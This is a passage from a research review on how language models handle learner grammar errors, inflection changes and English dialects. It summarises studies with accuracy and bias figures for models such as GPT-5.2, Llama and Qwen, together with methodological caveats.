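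Issam and colleagues also looked for attention heads that help correct errors. They switched off one head at a time and measured how far the wrong word's vectors then were from the correct word's. They call the heads that help bring the two together "Robustness Heads". For noun-number errors, these heads mainly attended to adjectives and determiners, the words most likely to reveal the right number. Models tuned on errors relied more on these heads, especially in the deeper layers. However, the researchers didn't measure how switching off a head affected the finished translation, so we don't know how much any of these heads matters for translation quality.

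Tuning the encoder alone worked almost as well as tuning the whole model, but tuning only the decoder did not. Most large language models have no separate encoder. Issam and colleagues expect these models to make similar corrections in their early layers, but they have not tested this.

### Learner errors in large language models

None of the tests of large language models described here measures how much wrong inflections alone lower a model's accuracy. Some combine wrong inflections with other changes to the text, and others allow only grammatical replacements or measure something else.

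The closest test is in *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias* (Marcuzzi, Christoph and colleagues, 2026). The researchers added four common types of learner error to prompts: wrong determiners, prepositions, spellings and verb forms. A program made the verb errors by replacing a verb with another of its inflections, much as MORPHEUS does, but it chose the replacements according to how often learners make each kind of mistake. The researchers tested five open-weight models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with 7 to 32 billion parameters.

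In WinoBias, one of their tests, the model must decide which of two people, such as a farmer or a librarian, a pronoun refers to. The bias score is the model's accuracy when the answer fits a gender stereotype minus its accuracy when it doesn't. With all four error types combined and errors in 20% of the words, at the upper end of what is typical for learners, the score rose from 29.2 to 31.8 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 6.7 to 10.4 for Qwen2.5 32B. When Marcuzzi and colleagues tested the types separately, preposition errors had the largest and most consistent effect on stereotyping, so verb forms were not the main problem. Fine-tuning on text with errors reduced the increase in bias, which suggests that this defence can also help large language models.

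Tests of accuracy have used heavier changes. *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos* tested GPT-5.2, the newest model in any of these tests, though it already has successors. The researchers rewrote questions to imitate the beginner-level English of people who speak eight other languages. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 85.7% to between 68.8% (Arabic) and 73.7% (French). Severe typing errors alone lowered it only to 80.8%. A much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, fell from 69.2% to between 55.3% and 58.8%, so the stronger model was no better protected.

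GPT-5.2's drop of 12 to 17 points is large but may not be due to inflection, because the rewrites also simplified sentences and changed the word order, and some may have lost information needed to answer the question. For all four models, the French versions were the easiest and the Arabic and Spanish ones were among the hardest, which could reflect differences in the quality of the rewrites. Zhou and colleagues found that fluency had much smaller effects on answer quality and that models mostly did not copy users' errors into their answers.

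The effect also depends on the task. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, the learner English lowered GPT-5.2's score from 78.4% to 64.3%, but DeepSeek-V3.2's only from 74.7% to 74.1%.

### Derivation in FLUKE

*FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and other models on many small changes to text, including derivation, which replaces a simple word with one that has a prefix or suffix. GPT-4o made these replacements, and people checked them. The table shows how often they changed a model's answer from right to wrong or from wrong to right. For named entity recognition, it gives the average change in F1 instead.

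| Task | BERT | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 | Llama 3.1 | GPT-5 | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding named entities | 1.9% | 3.7% | 2.0% | 1.3% | 9.5% | 8.2% |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to | 4.1% | 4.1% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 5.1% | 2.0% |
| Spotting contradictions in dialogue | 0.0% | 4.3% | 5.4% | 1.1% | 5.4% | 6.5% |
| Classifying sentiment | 3.4% | 2.3% | 6.9% | 2.3% | 3.4% | 4.6% |

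These results provide little evidence about ungrammatical word forms. The annotators' instructions include "she smiled at me bright" as an example to reject, because "bright" is ungrammatical there. Replacements can also have a different root, as when "assassinated" replaces "killed", so many may not be morphological substitutions.

The apparent weakness of the reasoning models is also uncertain. Each test had only about 100 examples. GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 ran with a setting that makes answers partly random, which was turned off for the other large language models. Some of the reasoning models' answers might therefore have changed even if the text had stayed the same. Otmakhova and colleagues could have measured this by running the unaltered examples twice, but they report no such test.

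One very low-effort defence tested was to tell GPT-5 in the prompt what kind of change the text contained. For derivation, this made the answers more stable on two tasks and less stable on the other two. Across all the types of change, it gave no consistent benefit.

### Dialect in large language models

FLUKE also includes sentences rewritten in Singlish (Colloquial Singapore English). The rewriting affected the correctness of 2.9% of GPT-5's answers about pronouns and 12.7% of DeepSeek R1's. On instruction following, the figures were 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for DeepSeek R1. Singlish differs from Standard English in vocabulary and sentence structure as well as inflection, and the test cannot separate the effects of these differences.

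*Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) compares several varieties of American English. The table covers only questions that a model answered correctly in Standard English and shows the percentage it also got right in the other variety.

| Variety | Test | Gemma 2B | Mistral 7B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African American English | BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 86.3 | 92.1 | 95.2 |
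| | MMLU | 85.1 | 92.7 | 92.6 |
| Appalachian English | BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 95.0 | 96.1 | 96.8 |
| | MMLU | 88.9 | 94.2 | 94.9 |
| Chicano English | BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 97.5 | 98.3 | 98.7 |
| | MMLU | 94.0 | 96.2 | 97.4 |

All three models did worst on African American English. The size of the losses is harder to interpret. The comparison covers only questions that a model first answered correctly, so scores can only fall, and the table leaves out questions that a model got right only in the dialect version. But the figures also include questions that the rewriting did not change, which makes the average loss smaller.

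Much of this research relies on artificial dialect text. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) instead uses excerpts from recorded interviews, from the same collection that Tan and colleagues used to test their encoding. It tests whether models can identify the dialect's grammatical features and whether they continue a conversation in the dialect or switch to mainstream American English. Both tasks measure familiarity with the dialect, but a model could do well on them and still give dialect speakers worse answers to their questions.
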